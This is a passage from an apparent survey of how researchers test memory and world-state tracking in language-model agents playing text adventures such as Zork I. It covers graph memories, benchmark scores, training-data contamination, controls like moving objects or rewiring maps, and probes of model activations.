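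AriGraph's comparison with its rivals is fairly well controlled because they shared a planner, but its agent also had two aids that depend on the graph. One listed the exits that the agent hadn't tried yet, and the other let it type "go to" and the name of a distant room, and a program worked out the route. Removing the list of exits lowered scores by at most 0.13 points. The published scores include no version without the "go to" command, and that command could matter a lot in a 36-room game with a limit of 150 steps. The choice of language model also matters a lot, since AriGraph with Llama 3 scored no better on Treasure Hunt than GPT-4 did with the plain transcript.

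*CoEx* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) changed both the agent's memory and its planning. A program updates one record of places and objects, and a language model writes what it has learned in another. A planner sets sub-goals and an actor carries them out. On 20 Jericho games with stated goals, CoEx made 55.5% of the possible progress, against 36.4% for ReAct. The paper tested the planner-and-actor split on planning puzzles rather than Jericho, against an agent that also had a different memory, so the results don't show whether the record of places and objects or the new planner helped on Jericho.

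One way to test the effect of added text is to give the agent a memory that takes up space but contains nothing useful. *Memorilla* (2026) includes a similar test. It adds a memory to the input of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and trains the memory while leaving the model unchanged. On TextWorld games, the model's average completion score was 0.186 with the full history, 0.153 with an untrained memory added and 0.242 with a trained one. The untrained memory made play worse, so the gain came from training. However, each agent had a budget of only 4,096 tokens, and the agent with full history used it up in 71% of its games, so the result is weak evidence about models that can read a whole transcript.

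Memory can also affect play without adding text, as KG-A2C's mask did. *MemPlan* (2026) applies this idea to language models by turning memories into rules for a planning program. For example, if an assumption has led to a failed command, the planner can no longer use it. MemPlan scored higher than AriGraph and its rivals on seven TextWorld tasks. This result suggests that memory may work better as a constraint on plans than as extra text, but seven tasks is a small sample, and the planner changed along with the memory.

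### Giving the agent the true graph

An experiment can remove the extractor's errors by giving the agent the game's own graph. If the agent then plays much better, errors in the graph it built were limiting its play; otherwise, the problem is how it uses the graph.

Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, did this with GATA, their agent for TextWorld's cooking games. GATA's notebook is a grid of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each possible triple, showing how strongly the agent believes it. The agent learned to fill in this grid by predicting the game's text, without ever seeing a true graph. Adhikari and colleagues compared it with an agent that used only the text, one whose updater had trained on true graphs, and one that received the complete true graph on every turn. These are the percentages of possible points in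 new games after training on 100 games:

| Agent | Level 1 (1 room) | Level 2 (1 room) | Level 3 (9 rooms) | Level 4 (6 rooms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 62.5 | 32.0 | 38.3 | 17.7 |
| Own graph and text | 62.5 | 33.0 | 46.7 | 25.9 |
| Updater trained on true graphs, and text | 62.5 | 32.0 | 51.7 | 21.8 |
| True graph | 95.0 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 37.3 |

Averaged over all levels and two training set sizes, GATA outperformed the text-only agent by 24.2% when it used its own graph and by 81.6% when it was given the true graph. With an updater trained on true graphs, the improvement was only 14.9%. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that this updater's errors built up during a game because it records each triple as either present or absent. Zelinka and colleagues had built the same kind of updater, and its errors also accumulated over whole games.

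Part of the advantage of the true graph has nothing to do with memory, because the graph includes facts that the player has never seen. Zelinka and colleagues called the part that the player has observed so far the *seen* graph, as opposed to the *full* graph. With $S$ for the agent's score under each condition, the gap between the true graph and the agent's own graph splits in two:

$$S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{own}} = (S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{seen}}) + (S_{\text{seen}} - S_{\text{own}})$$

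The first part comes from hidden information, which no memory could supply, and the second from the agent's mistakes in keeping its notes. Adhikari and colleagues didn't report a score with the seen graph, so their results don't show how large each part is.

The true graph almost tripled the score on level 2, even though that level has only one room and so no distant rooms to reveal or remember. Some of the gain could still come from hidden information, such as the contents of a closed fridge or a recipe the player hasn't read. But much of it probably comes from getting the facts in a clean form instead of working them out from the text. The agent's own graph helped only on the levels with several rooms, where there is something to remember.

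Even a perfect graph doesn't help an agent that can't use it. After training on only 20 games, the agent given the true graph scored 48.7 on level 1, below the text-only agent's 66.2.

Anokhin and colleagues used NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, for a test closer to the missing condition. One agent saw only its current room and averaged 342 points. Another also received a complete description of the explored part of the level and averaged 675. AriGraph's agent saw only the current room but kept its own graph, and it averaged 593. That is about three quarters of the way from the first score to the second, which suggests that the graph kept most of the useful information. The fraction is very uncertain, because each agent was run only three times and the AriGraph agent's scores had a spread of about 200 points.

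### Why a plain transcript can do as well

AriGraph beat full history by a wide margin, but other comparisons favor full history. On T2QBench, agents completed the most tasks when their history was in the prompt. *AMA-Bench* (2026) compared memory systems on six families of agent tasks and found that a long transcript was often the best option, while the memory systems' results varied widely. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 0.656 on LongMemEval, a test about long chat histories, and the same model scored 0.666 with the full history.

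One reason is that an extractor can drop details that turn out to matter, as AriGraph's results in Cooking show. Another is that many tests are short. GPT-4, given the full history, solved the two one-room levels of Adhikari and colleagues' cooking games but failed on the two with more rooms.

The model also matters. Anokhin and colleagues used a January 2024 version of GPT-4, while the agents on T2QBench used models from 2025, which are better at reading long texts. The tasks differ too, because most T2QBench tasks take only a few commands. The AriGraph comparison is worth repeating with a current model. An agent given the full history might catch up on Treasure Hunt, where the notes about keys stay true, but it would have a harder time on Cleaning.

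*Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) argues that a model can be more accurate with a small, well-chosen selection from the history than with all of it, because irrelevant text distracts the model. It adds that researchers usually present memory systems as cheaper or faster than full history, not as more accurate. Published rankings are hard to compare because test set-ups differ. *Less Context, More Accuracy* notes that the same memory system can be listed at 58%, 66% or 92%, depending on who ran the test.

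## Game scores and prior knowledge of Zork

The studies of graph memories mostly judged them by how well the agent played. That works only if good play depends on a good world model, which in this section means the agent's record of the game's state, including how the rooms connect. Checking the graph itself has a related problem. Zork's source code, maps and walkthroughs are online, so a language model may have learned in training that the leaflet is in the mailbox. In that case, a correct triple doesn't show that the model recorded anything from its own play.

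### Scores from 2025 and early 2026

*TALES* tested 34 models on 122 text games, 54 of them from Jericho. Each model got a short prompt and the transcript so far, and could play for 100 steps. The best average score was 100% on the TextWorld cooking games and 13.4% on the Jericho games. The step limit explains only part of this difference, because a player who followed the walkthroughs for 100 steps would score 57% on the Jericho games.

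In Zork I, no model got more than half of the points available in the first 100 steps. Some models tried to use objects they had seen in a different room, or went back and forth between the same places. Some spent a long time on a door after finding another way in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes out its reasoning before each command, often relied on facts that were no longer true. But the test deleted this reasoning after every step, so the model couldn't look back at its earlier conclusions.

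*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave models more time, allowing 500 steps, and used 25 Infocom games, including all three Zorks. The whole transcript stayed in the prompt, and the model could return to any earlier point in the game, but it had no notes, map or other tools. Phan and colleagues consider a game's own points a weak measure of progress, partly because many games award them for exploring. They instead marked the puzzles and events required to finish each game and counted the share that the model reached.

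Each model played once without help and once with InvisiClues, Infocom's official hint booklets, in its prompt. These are the average percentages of progress for some of the models:

| Model | Without clues | With clues | Games finished with clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 71.2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 3 |
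| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 0 |

No model finished a game without clues. Another 300 steps raised GPT-5's score without clues only to 41.2.

The clue booklets help with puzzles but don't track a player's location or inventory. They still nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, so much of this score depends on knowing solutions. The gain also suggests that the models couldn't recall all of these solutions from training, since otherwise the clues would have added little.

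Two of the errors that Phan and colleagues describe are clearly memory failures. In *Zork I*, the models had dropped a matchbook in the Atlantis Room but later recalled dropping it in the Studio. A walkthrough could not have supplied the right location, because it depended on what the player had done. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions in their transcript. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a summary of the same tests, adds that all the leading models struggled in the maze of *Zork I*.

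In *Playing With AI*, a University of Twente study, Gerrits (2026) had versions of ChatGPT 5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 play Zork I for up to 500 moves. Each version played five times with a short prompt and five times with detailed instructions. Gerrits reports 40 runs, although six versions with ten runs each would make 60. On average the models scored less than 10% of the 350 points. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75. Neither the detailed instructions nor a setting for longer reasoning made a noticeable difference, though five runs per prompt for each version are too few to rule out an effect.

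In this study, ChatGPT returned to the mailbox several times and tried to open it, although it had already taken the leaflet out. Its conversation contained the whole game so far, but the model didn't use that information.

The scores were also low because Gerrits's runs ended when the player died, whereas the models in TextQuests could go back and try again. Gerrits had no human players for comparison, but *zork-bench* (Aiken, 2026), a blog post about a home-made test, gives a rough idea of what to expect from people. Beginners who played Zork for an hour got no further than the language models, and Claude Sonnet got further than the beginners.

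### Newer models

Later models have done much better than the ones in these studies. Affine Layer's page *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* reports single runs of Zork I in which each model received the game's manual, a map and a guide to winning. The better models could take up to 400 actions. o3-pro scored 222 points in 348 actions. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro got almost to the end, but it had died earlier in the run. Each death takes away ten points, and a player who has lost points can't reach the total that opens the final part of the game. The table on the same page lists only 15 points for this run, which is probably a mistake because it conflicts with the description. A person with the same materials scored the full 350 points in 360 actions.

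*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra finished NetHack in September 2026, on its third attempt. The model wrote its own software for playing, kept notes in files and could read the game's source code. Because the levels are random, it couldn't have remembered the map from its training. It had to keep track of its situation for 37,140 turns, using its notes. A current model with notes and several attempts could very probably finish Zork I too.

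### Points without a map, and a map without points

A program with no world model can finish Zork I by typing the walkthrough's commands in order under Jericho's fixed random seed, without reading any of the game's replies. *A Zork 1 speedrun* (Plotkin, 2026) describes a public command list that David Fifield optimised to finish the game as fast as possible on an Apple II. A model that has memorised such a list could score well in the same way.

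A model can also build up its own list of commands. *Meta-TTL* (2026), which presents a method for improving an agent's instructions between attempts, gave an agent six attempts at the Jericho game *Balances*, each of at most 50 steps, and passed a numbered list of commands from one attempt to the next. The first list opened with "examine furniture" and "examine oats", which had each earned five points. The score rose from 10 on the first attempt to 25 on the sixth. Some of the gain came from testing new ideas, such as casting a spell on a horse, but the agent kept the points it had already found by repeating the same commands, which didn't require it to remember where the oats were in relation to anything else.

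Random events make it harder to replay a known solution. With a new random seed, the fight with the troll can go differently and the thief can turn up elsewhere, so a player has to read the game's replies and adapt. Changing the seed for every run is an easy way to make the score depend more on observation, but it also makes scores noisier and has no effect in the many Jericho games without random events.

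A player following a guide still has to keep some track of the state. In the Affine Layer tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely and was about to collect a painting, but it had picked up the leaflet at the start of the game. The guide's route goes up a chimney that the player can't climb while carrying too much, so the leaflet ruined the run. Given the same guide with an added instruction to drop the leaflet, the model reached 98 points.

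An agent can also have an accurate record and a low score, because Zork I gives points mostly for treasures. A player who has mapped the forest, noticed the locked grating and remembered where every tool is may have fewer points than one who knows much less but has taken the egg from the tree straight to the trophy case.

In one of Gerrits's examples, Claude remembered correctly where its treasures were, but this earned it no points because it failed to predict the effects of its own actions when planning. It was carrying too much to climb the chimney, so it dropped the treasures in the studio below and reached the trophy case with nothing to put in it. It then went back for them through the trap door, which crashed shut behind it, as it had earlier in the game.

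Giving the agent a perfect map doesn't reliably fix this. Aiken tested models with no map, a map they drew themselves, or the full map of Zork from the start. Models that drew their own maps found new rooms at similar rates, but results with the full map varied widely between models. Over 500 turns, most found less than half of the rooms and only a couple of treasures, whichever map they had.

A game score therefore combines knowledge of the solutions, memory, planning and some luck. For studying memory, it is most useful when comparing two agents that differ only in their memory, and even then it can't show which facts were stored correctly. The gap between task success and quiz scores in T2QBench is a reason to measure both.

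### How much models already know

There is good evidence that models have read about Zork. In TALES, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly mentioned Zork in its reasoning, and the researchers strongly suspect that it and other models trained on transcripts of the game. Aiken gives an example from the Loud Room, where the noise stops the player from taking a platinum bar until they type "echo". A model walked in and typed "echo" at once. *lmgame-Bench*, a benchmark of popular video games, lists this kind of training data contamination as one of three reasons why simply putting a model into a game isn't a reliable test.

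Gerrits couldn't rule out contamination but thought the low scores suggested little of it. This doesn't follow, because a model can learn a fact and fail to use it. In one printed example, Claude is lost in the maze and writes that the maze in Zork I has a specific solution, then proposes dropping objects to mark its path or trying directions systematically. It seems to have learned that a solution exists without being able to reproduce it. TALES also found strong hints of contamination alongside poor play.

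Researchers can also reveal answers in the prompt by accident. Gerrits's detailed instructions end by suggesting that the player open the mailbox and read the leaflet. From this, a model could infer on the first turn that the leaflet is in the mailbox, without having looked inside or read about Zork in training.

Partial knowledge of Zork may matter little for scores, because a model needs a long chain of correct actions to use it. It matters more for graphs, which are made of separate facts that a model can recall individually, such as that the egg is in the tree, the lantern is in the living room, and the trap door is under the rug. An agent could lose track of its game completely and still write a mostly correct graph of Zork I from prior knowledge.

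### Asking before play

The simplest control is to ask the model for its graph, or give it the quiz, before it types a command, as AgentOdyssey did. If $r$ is the share of facts the model gets right before play and $a$ the share it gets right afterwards, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a - r}{1 - r}$$

is the share of the missing facts that it picked up. Suppose a model gets 60% of the facts right before playing and 80% afterwards. Its gain is 0.5, so it learned half of what it hadn't known. Another model that starts at 0% and reaches 60% has a lower final score but learned more, with a gain of 0.6.

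This control takes almost no extra work and leaves the game unchanged. The researcher has to ask the model in a separate conversation, because otherwise it can later read its own guesses and mistake them for observations from the game.

The weakness is that a model may know more than it can state at the start. It might leave the Loud Room out when asked for a graph of Zork, then remember how to solve its puzzle when it reads the room's description. The score before play is a lower limit on what the model knows, so the gain can still include facts recalled from training. The formula also drops facts the model already knew, even though the model may have observed some of them during play and remembered them correctly.

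### Renaming and rewiring the rooms

If the rooms and objects have new names, a model can't rely on its memory of names like "West of House". Aiken's software can change the game's facts in this way, for example by replacing the jewelled egg in the tree with a pot of gold under a mushroom. Aiken's post doesn't yet give results for the changed version.

Renaming removes the most direct form of recall, but the structure of the game stays the same. A model may still recognise a field, a boarded-up house and a box with a piece of paper in it, whatever they are called. If the noisy room still goes quiet when the player types "echo", the old solution works. Made-up words like "blicket" would hide more, but they would also change the test by removing knowledge that a player is supposed to use, such as that a key may open a lock and that a lantern gives light. Every name also has to change consistently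 in the descriptions, the replies and the list of words the game accepts.

Rewiring changes where the exits lead. If "north" from West of House now leads to the forest and "south" leads to the north side of the house, a model that repeats the published map gets both edges wrong. Researchers can then sort the edges in the agent's map into those that match the new game, those that match only the original, and those that match neither. This makes rewiring the most useful control for mapping tests such as MANGO.

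Rewiring Zork's map is also a lot of work. Many descriptions mention directions, so each has to fit the new exits. The player must still be able to reach every treasure, and someone has to write and test a new walkthrough. Random rewiring can also make the world stranger than the original, for example by putting the kitchen window on a side of the house that the player can't reach. The test then becomes harder for reasons unrelated to prior knowledge.

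### Moving an object

Moving objects is a smaller change, and it can separate recall from observation one fact at a time. Suppose a researcher moves the leaflet from the mailbox to the kitchen. The player opens the mailbox and finds it empty, climbs through the window, sees the leaflet in the kitchen and leaves it there. The researcher asks where the leaflet is at each of these points, and again sixty turns later, when the player is underground.

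| Moment | Answer from the published game | Answer from this player's observations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first command | In the mailbox | Unknown |
| After opening the mailbox | In the mailbox | Not in the mailbox |
| After seeing the kitchen | In the mailbox | In the kitchen |
| Sixty turns later | In the mailbox | In the kitchen |

In the original game, the last three answers would be "in the mailbox" in both columns, so a correct answer wouldn't show whether it came from the agent's memory of the game or from its training. In the changed game, an agent that answers "in the kitchen" after sixty turns almost certainly remembers seeing the leaflet there, while one that answers "in the mailbox" is relying on its training, even though it has looked inside the mailbox and found nothing.

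An agent could get a single object right or wrong by chance, so the researcher should move several. Suppose the player has seen ten moved objects in their new places and left them there. Afterwards the agent locates six of them in their new places, three in their original places and one somewhere else, so it scores 6 out of 10. If it relied on recall to the same extent in the original game, the three old locations would count as correct and it would score 9 out of 10. Three of its four errors in the test came from prior knowledge rather than from mixing up rooms.

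A researcher can move an object by changing its parent in the object tree or by editing the source code that Microsoft released. The researcher also needs to check the game's text. For instance, the first description of the lantern places it on the trophy case, and would still do so if the lantern were moved to the attic. Some moves also break the game, such as putting the lantern deep underground, where the player can't safely reach it in the dark.

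This control is also unfair to a model that has learned a lot about Zork, because that knowledge is misleading here. The model has to ignore the mailbox as well as remember the kitchen, so a low score doesn't always mean a poor memory. The researcher can check by giving the same model a similar task in a game that can't have been in its training data.

Objects that the agent moves itself provide a version of this test without extra work. When an agent drops a matchbook in the Atlantis Room, no published source gives its location, so the error in TextQuests is evidence about memory even though the models may have read every walkthrough of Zork. Researchers could score these objects separately in any existing graph test, but this would cover few facts and leave out objects that players usually put in the same place, such as treasures in the trophy case.

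### Games that no model has read about

A model can't recall the particular world of a generated game, because the rooms and objects didn't exist when the model was trained. The program that generates the game can also produce a target graph and as many new worlds as the researcher wants. T2QBench and AgentOdyssey use such games.

Generated games are less realistic than games that people wrote. In TALES, the scores of 100% on the cooking games and 13.4% on Jericho suggest that results from short, repetitive generated games may not carry over to human-written ones. TextWorld has been public since 2018, so models may also have been trained on transcripts of its games. Those transcripts would show that a recipe lists what to collect and that a fridge usually holds food, but not where the fridge is in a new game.

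An unpublished game by a human author can have less predictable puzzles. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* describes a ten-room game that James wrote to test models. The player has to find three keys, and the hardest puzzle is a crank that rotates a different room, out of the player's sight. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved the game in 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect player.

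The agent had a map it could update, a list of hypotheses, a diagram of what causes what, and a log of its actions. It first guessed that the crank moved the room next door, then that the crank opened a gold lock, and it checked each guess by walking there. While checking the second, it noticed that a passage to the north had opened, and it corrected its diagram. James also checked that no part of the software was passing hints to the model. This is much better evidence of learning from play than a score on Zork, because the model had no published solution to recall, and its wrong guesses are what one would expect from a player who didn't know the answer.

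It is still only one successful run, and James had spent four months improving the agent's software on the same game. Ten rooms are also few compared with the 84 locations on MANGO's map of Zork I. An unpublished game also doesn't stay useful as a test for long. James's article explains how to get all three keys, so a model trained on it could know the solution before it starts.

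## What a right or wrong graph shows about memory

Using an unpublished game rules out recall from training, but other explanations for a correct graph remain. The agent writes the graph because a researcher asks for one, so any claim about the agent's memory has to be inferred from it. People commonly infer that an agent kept track of the world if its graph is right and lost track if its graph is wrong. Each inference depends on a premise that can be false.

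In this section, "world model" means the agent's record of the game's state, except in the part on simulators, where it means a predictor of what happens next.

### From a right graph to a good memory

Suppose an agent has played sixty turns of Zork I and its graph matches the target. The argument for a good memory goes like this:

1. The agent's graph is correct.
2. An agent can write a correct graph only if it kept track of the world while playing.
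3. So the agent kept track of the world, and could draw on that knowledge when it chose its commands.

Premise 2 is false for an agent that recalled the facts from its training or copied them from the latest room description. It can also be false for an agent with its whole transcript in the prompt. Such an agent might play for sixty turns with no up-to-date picture of the world, then work out the graph from the transcript when the researcher asks for it.

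There is good evidence that language models sometimes work this way. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the boxes' contents, describes changes such as removing a jar from Box 2, and ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. They then trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict facts from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

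The model CodeLlama-13B seems to have gathered the facts about one box when the text asked about it, without a finished picture of the other six. If it had kept track of all seven boxes as it read, a probe at the end of the text should have been able to find the box of every object. For objects that the text mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to tell whether an object was in the box that the last sentence asked about were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

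Tang and colleagues also found that the model handled a removal by marking the object as gone from everywhere, not just from one box. They predicted three kinds of mistakes from this and tested for them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model wrongly left the object out:

| What the text describes | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84 | 49 |
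| Removing a pill from one box when another box also has a pill | 56 | 27 |
| Removing a peach and then putting it in a different box | 62 | 1 |

Similar cases are common in text adventures, where players type commands that fail and pick up the same lantern many times. The larger model made fewer of these mistakes. Both models are old and answered without reasoning first, so a current agent that writes notes before every command may well track the game world more completely.

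The best reply to this objection is that rebuilding the state on demand isn't a fault in itself. For most purposes, a player who can work out where the lantern is whenever it matters knows where it is. The objection also doesn't apply to an agent that no longer has its transcript. If such an agent writes a correct graph from a memory module, it must have stored the facts or something from which it could infer them. If an agent still has its transcript, the researcher can delete it before asking for the graph and leave only the agent's own notes.

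The claim that the agent could use its knowledge during play also goes beyond memory. An agent can list the locked grating in its graph and still walk past it with the right key, just as it can after answering a quiz question correctly. This failure is likely if models gather facts mainly when a question names them. Tang and colleagues suggest that models may track less of the world when they don't know what the question will be.

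This objection narrows the conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because the agent had the fact but failed to act on it. That is enough for a researcher who only wants to know what the agent remembers, but predicting how it will play requires other evidence.

### From a wrong graph to a lost agent

The opposite argument looks simpler:

1. The agent's graph has errors.
2. An agent that had kept track of the world would have written a correct graph.
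3. So the agent lost track.

Here premise 2 assumes that the agent can find everything it knows and write it all as triples. The naming problem is one of several reasons to doubt this.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, tested models on short stories in which people carry objects from place to place. In one test, the model had to write where an object ended up. In the other, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the right ending of a sentence about the object's location than to a wrong one.

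Training the OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their scores for written answers by up to 52.4 points but didn't improve their probability scores. The smallest model's probability score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. So before this training, the models had mostly tracked the objects but were bad at answering questions about them. A researcher who looked only at written answers would have concluded that the models had lost track of the objects.

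A longer answer leaves more room for this kind of error. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) used the same boxes task but asked for the contents of all seven boxes at once. Smaller models often broke the required format or left out boxes, so the researchers forced the output into the right form. In a knowledge graph, a box that the model left out by mistake would look like one it had forgotten.

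An answer in a valid format can still be unfaithful. Nearly all the formal versions of small games that Djaffal and colleagues collected ran, but they matched their references poorly. The models were given the game's description, so these errors weren't failures of memory. All five models had lower precision than recall, so invented structure was a bigger problem than missing structure.

An agent can also make mistakes when looking things up. Li and colleagues examined errors on EMemBench by hand. In some, the agent counted attempts as successes, for example by adding up every chop at a tree instead of the pieces of wood it had collected. In others, it missed items in long lists and counts, or reached the right value in its explanation but gave a different final answer.

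Researchers can measure how much of the error comes from writing the graph. Before the test, they can give the agent a complete plain-language description of a game state and ask for the graph. Any errors in that graph have nothing to do with memory. If an agent scores 0.95 from a description and 0.60 from its own play, it is reasonable to attribute most of the difference to what happened during play.

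That control doesn't help with a fact that the agent stored but failed to find. But if an agent can't find a fact when asked for it directly, it probably won't find it during play either. It is then fair to say that the agent lost track, although the remedy is better search rather than more storage.

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tracking World States with Language Models* that writing out a chess position correctly is strong evidence that a model has tracked it, though a model that fails may still have done so. This is convincing for chess, where a model can hardly guess a whole position from an ordinary game. A correct graph is weaker evidence in Zork I, since many of the facts in it are the same in every game and available online.

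### Six steps from the text to the next command

Both arguments treat memory as one ability, but separating its steps makes it easier to see what a test measures. Suppose again that the player finds the locked grating and picks up a key much later.

The agent first has to *notice* the grating in the game's reply and *store* the fact, in its notes or by keeping the transcript. If somebody unlocks the grating, the agent has to *update* its record. When the agent finds the key, it has to *retrieve* the grating from that record and *infer* that the key might fit. It then has to *use* that inference by walking back and trying the key.

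| Test | Step it can isolate | What the researcher also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Graph after every command | Noticing and updating | The game's reply on that turn, to check that it revealed the fact |
| Graph at the end | None by itself | Earlier graphs, to see when a fact went missing |
| Quiz | Retrieving | A copy of the agent's store, to check that it contains the fact |
| Next-state prediction | Inferring | The true current state, placed in the prompt |
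| Play | Using | An answer showing that the agent has the fact at that moment |

None of these tests isolates storing. To do that, the researcher has to read the agent's notes and check whether they contain a fact the agent reported on the previous turn. This is easy with a memory module that keeps plain text. An agent with a full transcript loses nothing in storing, so its errors must come from another step.

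A researcher can use a quiz to tell retrieval failures from failures in later steps. The quiz prompt that Liu and colleagues published for T2QBench has a slot for context, followed by the question. A researcher can save the text that fills this slot. If the context places the apple in the kitchen but the agent answers "bedroom", retrieval worked and a later step failed.

An agent asked for a graph after every command can reread its earlier graphs and use them as notes that it wouldn't otherwise have. The researcher can avoid this by asking in a separate copy of the conversation. Asking after every command is worth the extra work because, with only a final graph, the error behind a wrong triple could have happened on any of the sixty turns. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) applies the same idea to chess by training models to give the complete position after every move, whereas earlier tests asked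 only for the final position.

Tests of updating also need to leave out facts that never changed, since a model can get them right by copying. In the boxes task, for example, a question about a box that no operation affected is trivial for this reason.

Another way to test updating is to make a small edit to the transcript. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues changed single details in short conversations, such as "he didn't" to "he did" in an answer about whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and asked yes-or-no questions about the original and edited versions. On the conversations edited by hand, the best models were right on every version in 49% of cases, although they answered 74% to 79% of the original questions correctly.

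The models were small or old, and some of them strongly preferred one answer. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters got 96% of the "no" questions right but only 11% of the "yes" questions, so its errors show little about what it had tracked. The design would still work well for graphs. If a researcher changes one word in a Zork transcript so that the player drops the lantern in the attic instead of the kitchen, exactly one triple in the agent's graph should change.

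### What plain triples can't record

An agent can also accurately remember things that a graph cannot represent, so a perfect graph score covers only part of what a player needs to know.

The brass lantern in Zork I runs on a battery that drains while it is lit. The triple (lantern, is, on) can stay true for hundreds of turns while the battery runs down. A researcher could add a triple with the number of turns left, but the player doesn't know that number. A careful player remembers roughly how long the lantern has been on and saves it for dark rooms, but the graph has no way to represent that knowledge.

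Suppose the player has dropped a painting underground and killed the thief. If the thief died first, the painting is safe. If the player dropped the painting first, the thief may have taken it before he died. The player's last observations could produce the same triples in both cases, so the graph may not show which happened first.

Memory modules can also blur the order of events. Li and colleagues found that with Qwen3-32B, the modules lowered scores on EMemBench's questions about order by 7.1 to 13.9 points. On LoCoMo, a test about long conversations, external memory raised scores on questions about time by 16.7 to 34.9 points. They attribute the contrast to the finer detail of game questions, which ask about single steps. But with GPT-5.1, LangMem raised the score on order questions in the games from 54.1% to 70.1%, so the effect depends on the model as well as the memory store.

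After the trap door in Zork I shuts behind the player, a graph can record (trap door, is, closed). It can't record that the door will shut if the player goes down, because that rule has a condition, an action and a result. An agent would have to keep a separate list of such rules.

Triples can't express probabilities or a choice between two facts. For example, one edit in PRAGWORLD changes "and" to "or", so that Jack put either apples or oranges in the backyard, and neither (apples, in, backyard) nor (oranges, in, backyard) is certain. The agent that Kumar and colleagues built for ALFWorld stores the player's location and inventory as plain facts and gives probabilities only for the locations of objects. This mixture would suit Zork.

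A missing triple can mean that the player searched and found nothing, or that the player never looked. For example, a graph with no triple placing a knife in the bedroom fits either case. Adding a triple such as (mailbox, is, searched) would let a reader conclude that the mailbox holds only what the graph lists there.

A more general solution is to label every possible fact about a game as true, false or unknown, given the text so far. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) did this for TextWorld games in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. If the text reveals that the only thing in a chest is an old key, "the chest contains an apple" is labeled false, even though the text hasn't mentioned an apple. Whether the player has eaten the apple stays unknown.

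### Reading the state from a model's activations

Li, Nye and Andreas used these labels to test whether a language model represents the state of a game without being asked to. They trained two models, BART and T5, to predict the next piece of text in transcripts of 4,000 TextWorld games. After training, they fitted a probe to the activations. To determine whether the model represented a wooden door as locked, for example, the probe averaged the activations at every mention of the door and chose one of the three labels.

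The probe on T5 got every fact right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, and got the whole state right in 53.8% of cases. The 96.9% is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the most common state for each object gives 81.8%, though that rule gets the whole state right only 1.8% of the time. A probe on an untrained network with random weights got the whole state right 11.3% of the time.

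A model may contain information that it never uses. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) raises this objection and reports that tests based on a model's predictions contradicted the probe results.

Li, Nye and Andreas had partly answered this question with an experiment on Alchemy, a dataset of texts about beakers of coloured liquid. They took one text in which somebody empties the first beaker and another in which somebody empties the second. They then copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but T5 continued as if they were. Its next instruction was possible with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. The activations therefore affected what the model wrote. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment on TextWorld.

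Drożdż and Heilbron cite a criticism that is harder to answer. Kim and Schuster found in 2023 that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases in which nothing had changed.

The results of the probes on T5 and those of Tang and colleagues seem to conflict on whether a model represents the whole state, but the models process text differently. T5 and BART have an encoder that processes the whole text at once, so the activations at an early mention of a chest can reflect later events. CodeLlama's activations at that point can't, because it reads from left to right, like the models behind current agents. The results of Tang and colleagues are therefore the better guide to agents. They suggest that asking a model for a graph may partly create the representation of the state that the graph is meant to reveal.

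Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. On the stories of Drożdż and Heilbron, two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no errors, while people's written answers fell from 87.2% correct on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest they read. These stories have at most four objects and four places, and the model has to say where an object is, which it can often do by finding the last sentence that moved the object. In the boxes task, the model has to say what a place contains, so it must consider every object that ever went in or out. A complete graph requires both kinds of answer, so success on the stories doesn't carry over to it.

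### Testing the state through behaviour

A researcher can also check whether a model's behaviour fits a consistent state, without using graphs or activations. The simplest check is whether the next move is legal, but this can be almost uninformative. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. Similarly, "look" is an acceptable command almost everywhere in Zork, so a model can use it legally without tracking the game's state.

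Vafa and colleagues propose two better tests. In the *compression* test, two histories lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, two histories lead to different states, and the model should allow different continuations after each, matching what is possible in that state.

In Zork I, a player can walk from West of House to Behind House by going north and then east, or south and then east. If nothing else has changed, "open window" should get the same reply after either walk, and a model should predict that. If the player has already opened the window on only one of the walks, the predictions should differ.

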